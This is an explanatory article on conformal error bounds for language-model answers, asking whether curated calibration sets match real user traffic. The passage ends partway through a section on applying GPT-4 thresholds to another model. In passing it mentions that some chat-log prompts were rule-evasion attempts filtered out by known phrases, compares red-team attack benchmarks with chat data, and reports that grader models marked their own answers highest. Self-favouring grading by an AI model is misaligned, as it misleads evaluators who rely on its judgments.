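# Do language model calibration sets represent real user traffic?

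## What a calibrated bound on model answers promises

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write fluent answers that are sometimes false. One line of research puts a statistical bound on these errors. For example, at most 10% of answers contain a false claim after filtering, or the system answers wrongly on at most 5% of prompts. The bound comes from a calibration set, a collection of prompts and model answers that somebody has checked for correctness. A procedure uses that set to calculate how cautious the system has to be. The system then applies that setting to its traffic, meaning the prompts (with their conversation context) that users send once it is in service.

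The arithmetic behind these bounds is short and correct, but it depends on the condition that, roughly, the calibration cases and the new case come from the same source. Researchers have mostly calibrated on curated question sets, and whether those resemble real user traffic is an empirical question. To see what a mismatch could undermine, it helps to know exactly what the bound guarantees and which step of the argument uses the condition.

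### Split conformal prediction

The underlying method is conformal prediction, which goes back to the statistician Vladimir Vovk and collaborators. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains its most common form, split conformal prediction, with an image classifier that assigns a probability to every possible label. We start with 500 labelled images that the classifier never saw in training. We give each a score equal to one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label, so a high score means a bad mistake. We then choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ and set a threshold at the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 451st. For a new image, we output every label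 whose score would be no higher than the threshold. This set contains the correct label with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The bound doesn't require a good classifier. If the scores are pure noise, the sets become too large to be useful, but they still contain the right label as often as promised. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that neither a badly fitted model nor a small $n$ breaks the bound.

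The bound can fail if the cases are not exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but Campos, Farinhas and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* that exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card depends on the others. Fifty trivia questions followed by one message from a worried parent are not exchangeable, because the parent's message always comes last.

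### Conformal factuality

An image classifier can reasonably output a set of labels, but outputting a set of answers is impractical for open-ended text. There is no practical limit to the number of acceptable biographies of one person, for example, and nobody wants to read them all. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by treating a statement as the set of all more specific statements that would imply it, so a vaguer statement represents a larger set. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every farm and town in the state. Deleting claims from an answer therefore enlarges the set it represents, as adding labels does for an image classifier, and the user still receives a single piece of text.

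Their algorithm, which they call conformal factuality, runs as follows.

1. For each calibration prompt, generate an answer and split it into small separate claims. Mohri and Hashimoto used OpenAI's GPT-4 for the answers and for the splitting.
2. Score every claim for how likely it is to be true. Their best scorer sampled five further answers to the same prompt and had GPT-4 count how many of them supported the claim.
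3. Check every claim and label it acceptable or not. They did this by hand, with Google, after finding many errors in earlier crowd-worked labels.
4. For each prompt, find the lowest safe cut-off: the lowest value such that, there and at every higher value, all the claims that survive are true.
5. Sort the $n$ cut-offs and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold.
6. For a new prompt, generate, split and score in the same way, delete every claim below the threshold, and merge the rest back into prose.

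As an example of step 4, suppose an answer has four claims with scores 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the claim scoring 3 is false. The lowest safe cut-off is then just above 3. This also deletes the true claim that scored 1, because the scorer ranked it below the false one. If an answer contains no false claims, its lowest safe cut-off is the bottom of the scale and nothing needs deleting.

An answer counts as correct even if the filter has deleted everything in it, because an empty answer asserts nothing. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the filter cut a biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore down to his dates, region and occupation. It deleted the whole biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, leaving only an admission of uncertainty and advice to try a search engine. Both outputs satisfy the bound. Coverage, the share of cases on which the promised property holds, does not measure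 how much of the answer is left.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on the first 50 prompts from each of three public sets: requests for biographies, questions typed into Google, and maths problems. The share of answers without a false claim rose from about 30% to 80% on the biographies, from 78% to 93% on the search questions and from 75% to 95% on the maths problems. Reaching 80% on the biographies meant removing around half of the claims. A gain of about 15 percentage points meant removing about a quarter of the claims on the search questions and only about a tenth on the maths problems. They also tried a looser target, which requires only a fixed fraction of the remaining claims to be true, but it kept few additional claims.

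These trade-offs are useful, though they come from very small samples. The scorer determines how good the trade-off is but doesn't affect whether the bound is valid, which can be proved in a few lines.

### Why the bound holds

The calibration prompts have lowest safe cut-offs $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and the new prompt has lowest safe cut-off $r_{n+1}$. The value of $r_{n+1}$ exists but is unknown, because nobody has labelled the new answer. We assume there are no ties (adding a little random noise removes them).

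If the $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, then so are their cut-offs, because one fixed procedure computes every one of them. The new cut-off is therefore equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted order. Let $r_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest calibration cut-off, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Then

$$P(r_{n+1} \le r_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Whenever $r_{n+1} \le r_{(k)}$, the threshold is at or above the lowest safe cut-off for the new answer, so every surviving claim is true.

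Only the words "equally likely" depend on exchangeability. If users' prompts lead the model to state falsehoods confidently more often than the calibration prompts do, $r_{n+1}$ ranks high too often, and $k/(n+1)$ is no longer the probability of the event. The calibration data would look the same either way, so checking the code or re-splitting the calibration set cannot reveal the problem.

With $n = 50$ calibration prompts and $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is the 41st smallest cut-off, because $51 \times 0.8 = 40.8$, which rounds up to 41. The average coverage is therefore 41/51, or about 0.804. Mohri and Hashimoto's general bounds on it are $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, here 0.80 and about 0.82. The upper bound also assumes that deleting claims never makes a true answer false, which holds as long as the merging step neither adds nor drops claims.

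The formula also limits how low an error rate a small calibration set can support. If $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, then $k$ is larger than $n$, no calibration cut-off is high enough, and the only safe policy is to delete everything. Fifty prompts cannot support an error rate under about 2%, however good the model is, and a 1% error rate requires at least 99 prompts.

### Average over what?

The 0.804 is an average in two respects, and both matter to anyone who means to rely on it.

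The bound holds on average over prompts, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which group A supplies 90% of the cases and group B the other 10%. A method that always succeeds on A and never on B still achieves the promised 90% coverage. Mohri and Hashimoto list this among the limitations of their own method, noting that if the calibration set spans several tasks or kinds of user, the error rate for any one of them may be far from the target. The mix of topics in a calibration set therefore determines the weights in the average that the bound controls.

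The second average is over calibration sets. The proof treats the calibration set as random, but a deployed system draws one set, computes one threshold and uses it for every later prompt. The coverage that threshold achieves depends on which set was drawn. If the cases are independent (exchangeability alone is too weak here) and there are no ties, the achieved coverage follows a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives its parameters as $k$ and $n-k+1$. For 50 prompts and $\alpha = 0.2$ this is Beta(41, 10), with mean 0.804 and standard deviation about 0.055.

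When teams calibrate for 80% coverage on 50 perfectly representative prompts, the achieved coverage falls below 80% for 44% of calibration sets, below 75% for about 16% and below 70% for about 4%. So roughly one team in six ends up with a system whose coverage is below 75%, purely by chance.

The experiments show this too. Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each set of 50 prompts 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The measured share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across splits. Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for such splits gives 0.07 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.2$, so 0.09 is about what one should expect from 25 calibration prompts and 25 test prompts. A good part of this variation is noise in the test half.

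One remedy is to label more prompts. The spread in coverage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with $n = 1000$ and a 90% target, the achieved coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. This is the source of the rule of thumb, repeated by Campos and colleagues, that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. The other remedy is to take a stricter threshold from the same data. With 50 prompts, using the 45th smallest cut-off instead of the 41st lowers the chance that coverage falls below 80% to just under 5%. Average coverage rises to 88%, but users lose more true claims.

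Calibration methods offer two kinds of guarantee about loss, which can be any penalty for a bad output, for instance 1 if a false claim gets through and 0 otherwise. The weaker kind bounds the expected loss averaged over both calibration sets and new prompts. The stricter kind ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold chosen from that set has an expected loss below the limit. A deployer has one calibration set and usually wants the stricter guarantee. The weaker one implies little about it, because an expected error rate of at most 5% does not by itself rule out a true rate of 50% for one calibration set in ten. Both guarantees bound only the average loss over prompts.

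### Calibrated abstention

Some systems leave the answer whole and decide only whether to give it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, did this with Google's Gemini Pro. They had the model produce one answer at its most deterministic setting and ten more with some randomness, then prompted it to count how many of the ten agreed with the first. The system abstained if the agreement score was below a threshold. On a dataset with long answers, the system answered more often with this score than with one based on the model's word probabilities. On short trivia answers, the two scores performed about equally.

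The loss for each prompt is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise, and it is averaged over all prompts, including those the system declined. This average is easy to mistake for the error rate among answered prompts, which can be much higher. If a system answers 400 of 1,000 prompts and gets 40 wrong, its average loss is 4%, but 10% of its answers are wrong. A system that never answers has a loss of zero. A report of such a bound therefore needs to include the answer rate, the share of prompts answered.

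To set the threshold, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues take the lowest value at which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

To keep the expected loss at or below 5%, the method adds one to both the number of wrong answers and the number of calibration prompts before computing the error rate. With 100 prompts, this allows four wrong answers, because 5/101 is just under 5%. Requiring only that the observed error rate be under 5% gives no guarantee, and according to the paper, the expected loss can exceed the limit when the calibration set is small.

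A bound that holds with high probability is usually computed from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in a fixed number of independent trials. Suppose a system with a threshold fixed in advance answered 100 calibration prompts and got two wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but a system with a true error rate of 6.2% would still make two errors or fewer in 5% of such samples, so 6.2% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. This bound applies to the error rate among answered prompts, which is the rate users care about. When the loss is counted over all 100 prompts and the limit is 5%, the extra confidence reduces the number of errors allowed from four, under the rule for expected loss, to one.

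That calculation assumes the developer chose the threshold in advance. A developer who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one with the best bound is more likely to accept a bad threshold by chance. If all 20 were unacceptable and the tests were independent, at least one would pass a 5% test 64% of the time. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure probability by the number of thresholds. Each of the 20 then gets 0.25%, and two errors in 100 answers support a bound no tighter than about 9.7%.

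Angelopoulos and Bates describe a less conservative alternative, fixed-sequence testing. The developer orders the thresholds before looking at the data, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The high-probability methods need no correction when the loss can't increase as the threshold rises, as with the number of wrong answers over all prompts. But the error rate among answered prompts can rise or fall, because a stricter threshold removes right answers along with wrong ones.

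### Everything that has to match

The proof assumes that the cut-offs are exchangeable, not the prompts. Each cut-off depends on a chain of components, any of which can differ between calibration and use.

| Component | How it enters the threshold |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Topic, difficulty, language and phrasing determine how often the model is confidently wrong |
| Context | Earlier turns, standing instructions and retrieved documents change the answer to the same question |
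| Model | A new version makes different mistakes and is sure of different things |
| Serving settings | Randomness and length limits change the answers, and the number of resamples changes the scores |
| Claim splitter and merger | The splitter decides what counts as one claim; the merger can reintroduce a deleted claim or add a new one |
| Scorer | It defines the scale on which the threshold is a number |
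| Labeller | The person, program or model that decides what counts as correct determines which cut-offs are safe |

Some of these are easy to hold fixed if someone remembers to. Mohri and Hashimoto published their prompts for splitting, scoring and merging, and report a temperature of 0 (no deliberate randomness) and a limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments). They called the model over one month under the name "gpt-4", which doesn't specify a version. If a deployer calibrates against a name like this, the provider may later serve a different model under it.

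The labeller is a special case because it does not run when the system is in use. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem holds for any consistent judge of truth, whether an expert, a crowd worker or an automatic checker, but it bounds errors as that judge defines them, which can differ from real errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 long answers by hand to test automatic methods of deciding whether an answer matched the reference. A common word-overlap measure misjudged 45 of them and a variant misjudged 13. They chose instead to have the language model rate the similarity, and tuned the threshold until four mistakes remained. They concluded that the error rates they measured could understate the true ones by up to 5 percentage points on average, which is large relative to a bound of 5% or 10%.

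Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) state these conditions most explicitly in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their method samples answers from a model until the collection contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability, and the guarantee holds with high probability over calibration draws. They assume that the labelling function is a good proxy for quality, and show that the bound still holds if the labeller rejects some good answers, as long as it never accepts a bad one. They suggest that real users would provide the most reliable labels, but that these are often too expensive to collect.

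Their first assumption is that prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, both in calibration and in use. They call this reasonable for the tasks they tested, which were answering trivia questions, summarising news articles and writing reports on chest X-rays, each with a single input and a single output. They say the assumption excludes multi-turn dialogue, where each prompt depends on earlier ones, and any shift in the prompts between calibration and testing. Both exclusions may well apply to a chat assistant calibrated on a public question set.

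## How curated question sets differ from what users send

Researchers have calibrated most published bounds on question sets built to compare models. Mohri and Hashimoto's biography prompts use names from FActScore, and only the name changes between prompts. Their maths problems come from MATH, and their search questions from Natural Questions, which is the closest of the three to everyday use. Other work on conformal prediction uses multiple-choice tests in the style of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each. Multiple choice suits the method because a set of two or three options is a usable output. But few chatbot users send multiple-choice questions, apart from students pasting in homework.

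Real people typed the queries in Natural Questions into a search engine. They expected a page of links, so they asked short questions that a web page might answer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that a search engine supports essentially one kind of exchange, in which the user enters a query and then reads. Chatbot users also describe their circumstances, revise a request over several turns and hand over whole tasks, such as editing a cover letter.

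Mohri and Hashimoto took the first 50 prompts of each set instead of a random 50. This doesn't affect their own tests, which stay within those 50. But applying the threshold even to the rest of the same dataset assumes that the file order is unrelated to the model's errors, which is doubtful for any file sorted by subject or source.

### What people use chatbots for

The most comprehensive usage figures come from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier on a representative sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations, 1.5 million of them according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance, meaning advice, ideas and explanations for the user's own situation, accounted for about 29% of messages and information seeking for 24%, according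 to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Writing accounted for roughly another 24%, and in about two-thirds of those requests users wanted changes to text they supplied. Programming was a small share. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

These numbers come from one product, ChatGPT. The later releases, such as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), cover only accounts that individuals manage and leave out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI says they probably underrepresent business and technical use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Anthropic's study of its own users found similar trends with a stronger emphasis on coding. A calibration set that matched consumer ChatGPT use would therefore probably contain too little code for Claude. It would also need to include pictures, because OpenAI's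 *From asking to doing* (2026) puts requests to make, analyse or find media at 7.8% of messages, and at more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

The mix also varies between countries, sometimes in ways that broad categories don't show. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. When they clustered each country's conversations separately, they found local uses that OpenAI's 24 categories don't separate out, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. "Practical guidance" covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice, and a model may well be reliable on one and not the other. So a calibration set can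 match the published topic shares exactly and still have the wrong mix within a topic. The participants were online gig workers who shared their histories for pay, and two-thirds were men, so the percentages describe that group rather than the four countries as a whole.

Even a record of real chats can have the wrong mix of requests for a given product. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from users who got free access in return for letting researchers record their conversations. Writing was the largest topic group, whereas practical guidance comes first in OpenAI's global data. Translation was the most common specific request. Most conversations were work-related, unlike in OpenAI's data, partly because Ma and colleagues count academic and technical requests as work.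 But they took their topic categories from OpenAI's study, so definitions are unlikely to explain why writing comes first.

### How much traffic can be true or false

A bound on false claims is meaningful only when an answer can be false. The 2025 shares for consumer ChatGPT allow a rough estimate of how much traffic involves such answers.

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Can the answer be true or false? |
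|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 24% | Nearly always |
| Tutoring | 10% | Mostly |
| Other practical guidance | 19% | Sometimes: health and how-to advice contains facts, brainstorming mostly doesn't |
| Technical help | 5% | Mostly, though for code the test is whether it works |
| Writing | 24% | Seldom in the sense of a factual question |
| Everything else, including images, small talk and role play | 18% | Seldom |

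Information seeking, tutoring and technical help make up 39% of messages, and including all other practical guidance brings the total to 58%. So perhaps 40–60% of messages ask for something that can be true or false, depending mostly on how one counts advice. An expert could check the claim "This rash needs a doctor within 24 hours", but not "Terracotta would warm up the room".

Answers to the remaining messages can still contain falsehoods, such as an invented degree in a cover letter or a summary that misreports the document. But many contain no factual claims, and a labeller still has to classify them. Mohri and Hashimoto sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and accepted the first two kinds. Under that rule, an answer containing only opinions counts as correct. A chatbot used mostly for brainstorming could therefore have high coverage without being any more accurate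 about facts.

The share of factual requests can be low even in a field where mistakes are harmful. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, extracted 14,727 prompts about digital security and privacy from WildChat. Earlier tests of models in this field used misconceptions and frequently asked questions that experts had written down. Kim and colleagues wanted real requests for recommendations, guidance or specific information, and had to read 1,659 prompts to collect 270. Many of the others were requests for code or for writing, such as a reply to a scam email. The ratio is only a rough guide, because they kept reading until each of nine categories had 30 suitable prompts.

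### Length, language and earlier turns

Prompts from the three sets that Mohri and Hashimoto used are in English and seldom longer than a short paragraph. In WildChat, only about half of the 3.2 million conversations are in English, and Kim and colleagues found prompts of up to 700,000 characters. The longest were mostly pasted code or documents, or attempts to get the model to break its rules. They discarded everything over 7,000 characters, along with prompts that began with a known phrase for evading the rules, which reduced 2.3 million distinct prompts to 1.7 million. This suited their purpose, since none of the security questions they had seen was that long. But a developer who cleaned a calibration set in the same way would remove a large part of the traffic, including cases where the model has to read a long document correctly.

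It is hard to say how often prompts depend on earlier turns. Kim and colleagues checked 100 conversations and found that 10 of the 171 security prompts (5.8%) relied on the surrounding conversation. Security questions may be unusually self-contained, so this rate might not carry over to editing or planning, where "make it shorter" is a normal message.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, built 12,000 test cases from WildChat conversations in which the user followed up with a correction or clarification. The queries average 366 tokens, and the follow-ups reveal about three distinct expectations per case. Because Li and colleagues selected conversations with these follow-ups, their set can't be used to estimate how common such follow-ups are. They also report that more than 70% of the items in WildBench, an earlier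 test set drawn from the same logs, have a single turn, and that its creators filtered the items by difficulty. Selecting real prompts for difficulty or interest can make a test set unrepresentative of user traffic.

### Studies that measure the gap

The most detailed comparison concerns climate change. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) uses about 6,000 real queries and about 3,000 questions from the ClimaQA benchmark. The real queries include 1,706 from WildChat, 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M (another public chat log) and 3,033 that members of the French public sent to a specialised climate chatbot. Language models generated the ClimaQA questions from textbooks, and experts annotated a subset. A language model labelled every item with up to three topics, three user intents and three expected forms of answer, giving more weight to the labels it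 ranked higher. The paper then compares the proportions of each label in the real queries and the benchmark.

The three sources of real queries had very similar topic mixes, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 (1 means identical proportions). The benchmark's topic mix was very different from all three. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among real queries, and almost no benchmark questions covered climate policy or the energy transition. About 60% of benchmark questions were requests to look up a fact, about 40 percentage points more than among real queries, where users more often wanted advice or a piece of writing. Most benchmark questions required a value, a brief statement or a choice among options, while users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists.

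Liu and colleagues found that the differences in intent and form remained when they restricted both groups to atmospheric science. The topic imbalance therefore doesn't fully explain those differences, even though atmospheric science lends itself to short factual answers, and rebalancing a calibration set's topics may not remove them. The comparison covers only one subject, one family of benchmarks, and the first message of each conversation.

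In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool over about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites across many subjects. They queried it with descriptions of use that a model had written from summaries of real conversations with Claude. When the query named a broad skill, such as creative writing, a second model judged 84% of the top 20 results at least partly relevant. For concrete applications, such as tips for winter gardening, the figure was 56%. The search tool could have caused some of that drop, but items picked at random showed the same pattern, with 31% relevant to a given skill and 4.5% to a given application. Benchmarks appear to cover the skills users need much better than the specific applications they ask about.

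Similar doubts apply to tests of harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 in shared words and 0.19 in meaning, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and chat queries. This threefold difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because prompts on one subject will resemble each other more than they resemble a broad mixture, and two random chat queries are seldom alike either.

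Kaur's more important caveat is that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, and a set of attack prompts could differ greatly from that and still resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. AdvBench is a poor calibration set for claims about everyday users, but this comparison doesn't show whether it is also a poor one for claims about attackers.

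Wording can also affect a model's accuracy when the question stays the same. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite three benchmarks, covering reading comprehension, common sense and data-science code, in the voices of 1,200 personas. Each persona combined an interest or occupation with an attribute such as age, education or native language. Rewrites that had lost the information needed for the answer were removed, and rewrites in standard American English served as the baseline. Across ten models, most personas lowered the scores. The effect on a single model varied by 15–80% between personas, and some styles scored consistently badly across models. The styles are a model's imitation of how such people write, and Truong and colleagues don't claim that they match real users. The experiment shows that models are sensitive to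 style, so it is risky to assume that they have the same error rate on tidy exam prose and hurried messages.

### The case for curated sets

Benchmarks differ from user traffic partly for good reasons, mainly that their questions have known answers. Liu and colleagues considered building a benchmark directly from user queries but concluded that the queries were too open-ended and context-dependent to obtain reference answers at scale. Kim and colleagues did build one from 270 prompts, but grading the answers took much more work than grading a maths problem with a known solution. For each prompt, two models each drafted a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and two researchers reviewed all 540 drafts. When models then graded answers against the final checklists, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest marks, so the researchers averaged the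 marks from three graders.

A fixed public set also lets other people repeat the calibration. If a developer replaces the model and recalibrates on the same prompts, any change in the threshold comes from the model, not from a different sample of users.

Curated sets can also deliberately include rare and difficult cases. Kaur calculates that if a failure occurs on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of containing no example of it. Someone who knows what the failure looks like can spend an afternoon writing 50 prompts that provoke it. These prompts can show whether the failure exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often users run into it, and a marginal guarantee depends on that frequency.

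Curators could make their questions more like those users send and still have reliable answers. Liu and colleagues suggest sampling benchmark questions from the latest assessment reports of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel. They found that the reports' topic mix had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.86 with each of the three sources of real queries. Sampling from the reports would fix much of the topic mismatch, but curators would still need to address differences in intent and form separately.

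### Why a harder set is not automatically safe

It is tempting to argue that a difficult calibration set errs on the side of caution. If the threshold keeps errors under 10% on hard questions, surely it will do so on the easier ones that most users ask. This would follow if traffic were easier in one specific sense. Let $r$ be the lowest safe cut-off for an answer and $t$ the threshold chosen on the calibration set. The argument needs

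$$P_{\text{traffic}}(r \le t) \ge P_{\text{calibration}}(r \le t),$$

so that the threshold is high enough for at least as large a share of real answers as of calibration answers. "Hard" usually means that the model is often wrong. The threshold depends on something else, namely how high the false claims score when the model is wrong.

An error bound can fail on real traffic even when the traffic is easier than the calibration set, meaning that fewer answers contain a false claim. One scorer from conformal factuality counts how many of five further answers support each claim. Suppose that 70% of the answers to a hard calibration set contain a false claim, but that no false claim is supported by more than two further answers, because the model is guessing and its guesses disagree. Keeping only claims with support from three or more answers then removes every error. Now suppose that only 25%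 of answers to real traffic contain a false claim, but that in 15% of answers a false claim is supported by all five further answers. The same threshold keeps those claims, so at least 15% of filtered answers contain an error, which exceeds the 10% limit the threshold was meant to guarantee.

Confident errors of this kind can have ordinary causes, such as a popular misconception or a pasted document with a wrong figure, either of which can produce the same wrong answer every time. A calibration set of obscure biographies has few of either. Mohri and Hashimoto's results also suggest that accuracy alone is a poor guide. GPT-4 started out about equally accurate on the search questions and the maths problems, but the same gain in correctness required deleting a much larger share of its claims on the search questions.

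When a harder set gives a cautious threshold, the filter deletes true claims that users would have seen under a representative threshold, or the system declines questions it could have answered. The developer can't tell from the calibration data how often this happens to users, because the answer rate and the share of deleted claims measured there describe the hard questions.

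## What a mismatch does to the promised error rate

A threshold high enough for 90% of calibration answers may be high enough for a larger or smaller share of the answers users receive. The gap between these two shares has a mathematical limit, but that limit depends on a distance that developers can seldom measure. Experiments show large losses even when the questions stay the same.

### How far coverage can fall

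In conformal prediction, each calibration case has a score $r$ that is used to calculate the threshold. In conformal factuality, this score is the answer's lowest safe cut-off, not the support count of a single claim. Let $P$ be the distribution of scores for prompts like those in the calibration set, and $Q$ the distribution for users' prompts. Once a developer has fixed the threshold $t$, coverage is $P(r \le t)$ on calibration-like prompts and $Q(r \le t)$ on users' prompts. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) defines the coverage gap as the absolute difference between the two.

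The total variation distance limits this gap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. "The score is at most $t$" is one such event, so

$$Q(r \le t) \ge P(r \le t) - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at least $1-\alpha$, so average coverage in use is at least $1-\alpha-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$. The argument requires the new case to be independent of the calibration set, so that $t$ can be treated as a fixed number.

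Coverage can fall by as much as the bound allows. Suppose 50% of calibration scores are low, 40% are medium and 10% are high, while the shares in traffic are 40%, 30% and 30%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.2. A threshold at "medium" covers 90% of calibration answers but only 70% of traffic, so coverage falls by the full 20 points.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general result that does not require independence, so it also covers data such as several messages from one user. They swap the new case with one calibration case in the list of all $n+1$ scores and measure how much the list's distribution changes. The loss of coverage is at most the average of these changes over the calibration cases. This generality makes the bound looser when the cases are independent. A distance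 of $d$ between the two distributions then allows a loss of up to $2d-d^2$, so a distance of 0.3 allows a loss of 51 percentage points instead of 30.

### Why only the scores have to match

Barber and colleagues emphasise that the bound depends on the distance between scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data. The raw distance between user prompts and almost any curated set is close to 1, so a bound based on it would guarantee nothing. For example, hardly any user message follows the template of Mohri and Hashimoto's biography requests.

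The scores could still be similar even when the prompts are clearly different. A model might make mistakes equally often on biographies and on users' questions, and be equally confident in those mistakes. The threshold would then carry over. Strictly, this only requires that the same share of answers score at or below $t$ in both sets.

It is difficult to show that a calibration set represents real user traffic, because an answer's score, the lowest safe cut-off, depends on which of its claims are false. Suppose every claim in two answers has the maximum support of five resamples. If all the claims in the first answer are true, its cut-off is at the bottom of the scale, but one false claim in the second puts its cut-off above the top. A developer who looks only at support counts would miss this difference, so two sets of prompts can have identical support counts and very different error rates.

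Finding the distance therefore requires labeled answers to real traffic. But anyone with enough of those labels could calibrate on them directly, or count the errors that get past the existing threshold. The bound is useful for understanding what kind of similarity matters, but developers can seldom use it to get a number for a safety claim.

Some methods try to work without labels. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which is aimed at developers with unlabelled data, bounds the average coverage gap across all coverage targets from 0 to 100%. That average can be small even when the gap at the target in use is large. For example, a threshold calibrated for 90% coverage could deliver 60% even if the average gap were only 4.5 percentage points.

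### A change in the mix of questions

When only the mix of questions changes, the effect on the error rate is easy to calculate. Suppose that after filtering, 4% of answers to common questions and 34% of answers to obscure ones still contain a false claim. If the calibration set is 80% common questions and 20% obscure ones, but real traffic is half and half, the error rate rises from 10% in calibration to 19% in use.

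| | Common | Obscure | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate after filtering | 4% | 34% | |
| Share of calibration set | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of traffic | 50% | 50% | 19% |

The developer calibrated for a 10% error rate and users get 19%, even though the model's error rate on each kind of question hasn't changed. The increase is the change in share multiplied by the difference in error rates: 0.3 × 30 points = 9 points.

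The total variation bound is much more pessimistic. The mix changed by 0.3, so the two score distributions can differ by at most 0.3, which alone would allow the error rate to rise from 10% to 40%. The rate can't reach 40% here, because even traffic made up entirely of obscure questions would have an error rate of 34%. Knowing each group's error rate gives a much better answer than knowing the distance.

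Those group rates are hard to estimate from a small calibration set. In a set of 50 prompts with this mix, ten would be obscure. An estimate of 34% from ten prompts has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that each kind of question has the same error rate in the calibration set as in user traffic. If the filter let errors through on 50% of users' obscure questions instead of 34%, the overall error rate would be 27%.

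Differences this large in the mix of requests do occur. In Liu, Xie and Jiang's climate comparison, the share of fact look-ups was about 40 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among real queries. If a filter let errors through on 5% of look-ups and 20% of other requests, that difference alone would make its error rate about 6 percentage points higher on the real queries than on the benchmark.

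### Applying GPT-4's thresholds to other models

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the calibration answers come from a different model. The setting was retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives a reference text along with the question. The researchers calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 answers, with 50 hand-labelled items for each of three datasets. They applied the resulting thresholds to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on FActScore biographies, about 1,000 MATH problems and 1,000 search questions from Natural Questions. For comparison, they calibrated on 50 queries answered by the model under test.

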